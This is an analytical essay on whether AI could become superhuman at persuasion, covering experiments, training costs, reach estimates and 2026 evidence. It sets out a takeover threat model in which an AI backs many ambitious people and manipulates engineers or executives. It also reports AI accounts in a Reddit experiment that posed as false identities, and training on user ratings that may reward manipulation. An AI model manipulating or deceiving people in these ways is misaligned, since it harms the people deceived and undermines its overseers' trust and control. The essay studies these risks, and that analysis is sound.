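Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to become superhuman at persuasion in the near future. But after reports in November 2026 that AI was greatly speeding up AI research, Linch considers it somewhat less likely that this will happen before AI research is fully automated. Linch revised this estimate because research was progressing faster, not because of new evidence that persuasion is hard.

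### Five routes to more influence

AI could gain influence over people in at least five ways, and human evolution tells us much more about some of them than others.

| Route | What limits people | Does evolutionary evidence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading people better | Partly the brain, partly how much the listener reveals | Yes, since selection probably favoured this skill |
| More information per minute | Recall, speech and typing | A little for recall and speech, not for typing |
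| Remembering each person | The brain's memory | Somewhat, through the loose link between brains and group size |
| Many conversations at once | Having one body and one voice | No, since a larger brain wouldn't change this |
| Trust earned by being useful | Time, and how many subjects one person can master | A little, since our ancestors also relied on useful allies |

The evolutionary argument applies most directly to persuading people by reading them better, and so far better reading has added little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official expert review, some studies of personalised messages found gains of about 3 points, while others found small or no gains.

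AI may be better at getting people to reveal things. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes experiments by the UK AI Security Institute in which 16,000 people played games of deception. The players had an incentive not to share information with an AI, yet AI systems were superhuman at extracting their secrets. People lose little by giving away a secret in a game, so they might be more careful with a real one.

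Most persuasion experiments pair the AI with a stranger for one short conversation, so they can't show the effect of remembering earlier conversations. An assistant with a year of someone's messages would have far more information about that person than researchers usually supply, though the extra information might not make it more persuasive.

Trust could matter most when people ask for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied how 2,012 people chose books when one in five was sponsored. Random choice would give sponsored books a 20% share. Their actual share ranged from 22% to 61%, depending on how the system promoted them. An increase to 61% is a large effect, though few people care much which book they get.

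People can also become attached to an AI system. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants sought more companionship from AI even as they enjoyed it less. Attachment would give an AI repeated chances to persuade the same person, but this result doesn't show that attached users are easier to persuade.

### Can AI practise persuasion?

Some sceptics expect slow progress because persuasion is hard to practise. Models learn about people mostly from text and human ratings, which seldom record whether a model has changed anyone's mind. Practising on real people takes time and money.

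We can estimate how much money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, paid about $2.39 for each conversation on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Suppose that changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a developer wants to know which of two ways of arguing works better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, the developer needs

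$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{1^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

conversations for each, which would cost about $30,000 in total. A large AI company could afford thousands of such tests.

Suppose the developer cares about what people think months later, when only 14% of the difference remains. Detecting a difference of 0.14 points takes about 50 times as many conversations, so each test would cost $1.5 million and last for months. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for lasting influence than for short conversations.

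Using simulated people is cheaper than using real ones. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a small Llama model on about 2,700 examples by having it try to persuade a larger one. It became about as persuasive as some larger models, but remained less persuasive than the leading ones.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) adds feedback during the conversation. After each reply, the researchers probe the listening model's belief and reward the persuader for any change. This worked better than rewarding only the final outcome, and the persuader also did well against listening models that weren't used in its training.

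The listeners in both studies were AI models, so the persuaders may have learned tricks that don't work on people. Gausen argues that tests with simulated users can show whether a model produces persuasive arguments, but not how those arguments affect people. But GPT-4 has successfully predicted the results of survey experiments, which suggests that simulated people could at least help a persuader choose between messages.

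AI companies also have hundreds of millions of real users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that ordinary training on users' ratings may already reward models for manipulating them. It adds that training on whether users were convinced makes models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a persuasion model. Feedback in sales is quick because a customer either buys or doesn't, which may be why training on commercial conversations worked so well.

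The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that every tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.8 points to a model's persuasive effect. If that continues, doubling an effect of 12.9 points would take about seven such increases, or roughly 15 million times as much compute. Training aimed at persuasion is more likely to bring rapid improvement than gains in general ability, so the pace depends partly on whether developers choose to do it.

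### Would a small advantage be enough?

One argument from history is that AI could be dangerous without being much more persuasive than people. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler each took control of a large country with an ordinary human brain, so human skill is sometimes enough to gain that much power. An AI system could also back many ambitious people at once and wait years for a crisis.

We remember these men because they succeeded, and luck was part of the reason. Suppose only one in 1,000 people with Lenin's talent and ambition ever runs a country. If an AI system doubled each person's chance, 998 out of 1,000 would still fail. But if it backed 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one would succeed is

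$$1-(1-0.002)^{1000} \approx 86\%.$$

Without any improvement in their chances, it would still be 63%. In this invented example, making 1,000 attempts matters far more than being twice as good at each. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unrealistic because if journalists exposed one politician as the choice of an AI system, voters would start to suspect the others.

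These rulers also had soldiers and police. Lenin spent most of the years from 1900 to 1917 in exile, and his party took power by force after a world war and an earlier revolution had weakened the state. Their careers show what persuasion and force can achieve together, so they are weaker evidence about persuasion alone.

An AI persuader would have rivals too, and if two candidates use equally good systems, much of the advantage cancels out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. They also suggest that people might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, though so far labelling messages that way hasn't made them less persuasive.

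Getting people to listen may be the biggest obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that contacted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 conversations of that length.

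A small advantage in persuasion would matter most with a few powerful people who are already listening. An AI system doesn't have to compete for the attention of the engineers who test it, or of an executive who asks it for advice every day. This is one reason to take seriously Linch's view that superhuman manipulation is a key capability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. But we can't judge from experiments on policy opinions and small donations how easily such people would give in, especially if they knew the AI might be trying to manipulate them.

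### Multiplying skill by reach

For a mass audience, the lasting change in opinion is roughly

$$\text{number of people} \times \text{effect per conversation} \times \text{share of the effect retained}.$$

Suppose 200 canvassers each talk to 500 people. The table uses immediate effects of 7.3 points for human persuaders and 12.9 for AI, which come from the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues later followed up. It assumes that 14% of each effect lasts.

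To estimate how many people an AI system could reach, we can use a test in which Chen and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms offering $1 for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.15 million conversations. The last row is for a hypothetical popular assistant with a slight bias on one issue, and uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users.

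| Persuader | People | Immediate effect (points) | Total lasting change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 canvassers | 100,000 | 7.3 | 0.10 million |
| AI with the same audience | 100,000 | 12.9 | 0.18 million |
| AI no better than the canvassers, using adverts | 1.15 million | 7.3 | 1.2 million |
| AI with its full advantage, using adverts | 1.15 million | 12.9 | 2.1 million |
| Slightly biased assistant | 700 million | 0.7 | 69 million |

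AI's greater skill multiplies the total by 1.8, while reaching more people through adverts multiplies it by 11.5. The biased assistant has about a tenth of the canvassers' effect on each person but by far the largest total, because it already has everyone's attention. The 0.7-point figure is invented, and a real bias might have no lasting effect. Still, the example helps explain why Altman, in Cowen's 2025 interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

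The total number of points people move on an attitude scale doesn't show how many votes changed. A total of 100,000 points could mean that 100,000 people each moved from 60 to 61, which would probably change very few votes, or that 2,000 people each moved from 25 to 75, which might change many.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on votes. Their chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Support for this policy rose by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and was still about 5 points higher a month later. If every 100 conversations produced five votes, the 1.15 million conversations would produce 57,000 votes, or about 0.04% of the votes in a US presidential election. This estimate is generous, because someone can support the policy and still vote for a candidate who opposes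 it.

They put the cost at $48 to $74 per vote for the chatbot and $100 for video adverts, but they assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in their survey, while adverts would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

### Forecasts made in 2026

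The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that the risk from AI manipulation could rise sharply because of better training and people's growing dependence on AI, or level off because influencing people is more complicated outside the laboratory. The report found little systematic evidence that real-world manipulation by AI was widespread or more effective than human efforts. It came out before the comparisons with elite debaters and canvassers, so its account of what AI can do in conversation is already out of date.

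Tadepalli argued in November that success in experiments hasn't carried over to real life. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This rules out an enormous effect but little else, because an AI-generated video is still a one-way advert and nobody could detect an effect of 0.04% in an election result.

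Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five campaigns reached much of a real audience. Some claims from a more recent Russian campaign spread far enough to draw official denials, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). That campaign also ran a fake research centre with human staff, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

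In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch judged AI's persuasive ability in the broad sense to be somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. The December article adds that salespeople, marketers and others in similar work have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office workers, much more slowly than programmers. We would expect faster adoption if AI were already better than most professionals, so this is reasonable evidence that it isn't, although much of that work happens face to face or over the phone, where a text-based system can't easily replace anyone.

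One real-world result suggests the opposite. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. Some claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim. The forum's members hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, so their reactions were more natural than those of paid participants, but they had asked for counterarguments.

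Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention and changing settled views to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. That seems right for campaigns that have to interrupt people. It is less convincing for chatbots that people choose to use. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year. Most of these users want help with something other than politics, but the company that runs the chatbot doesn't have to pay for their attention.
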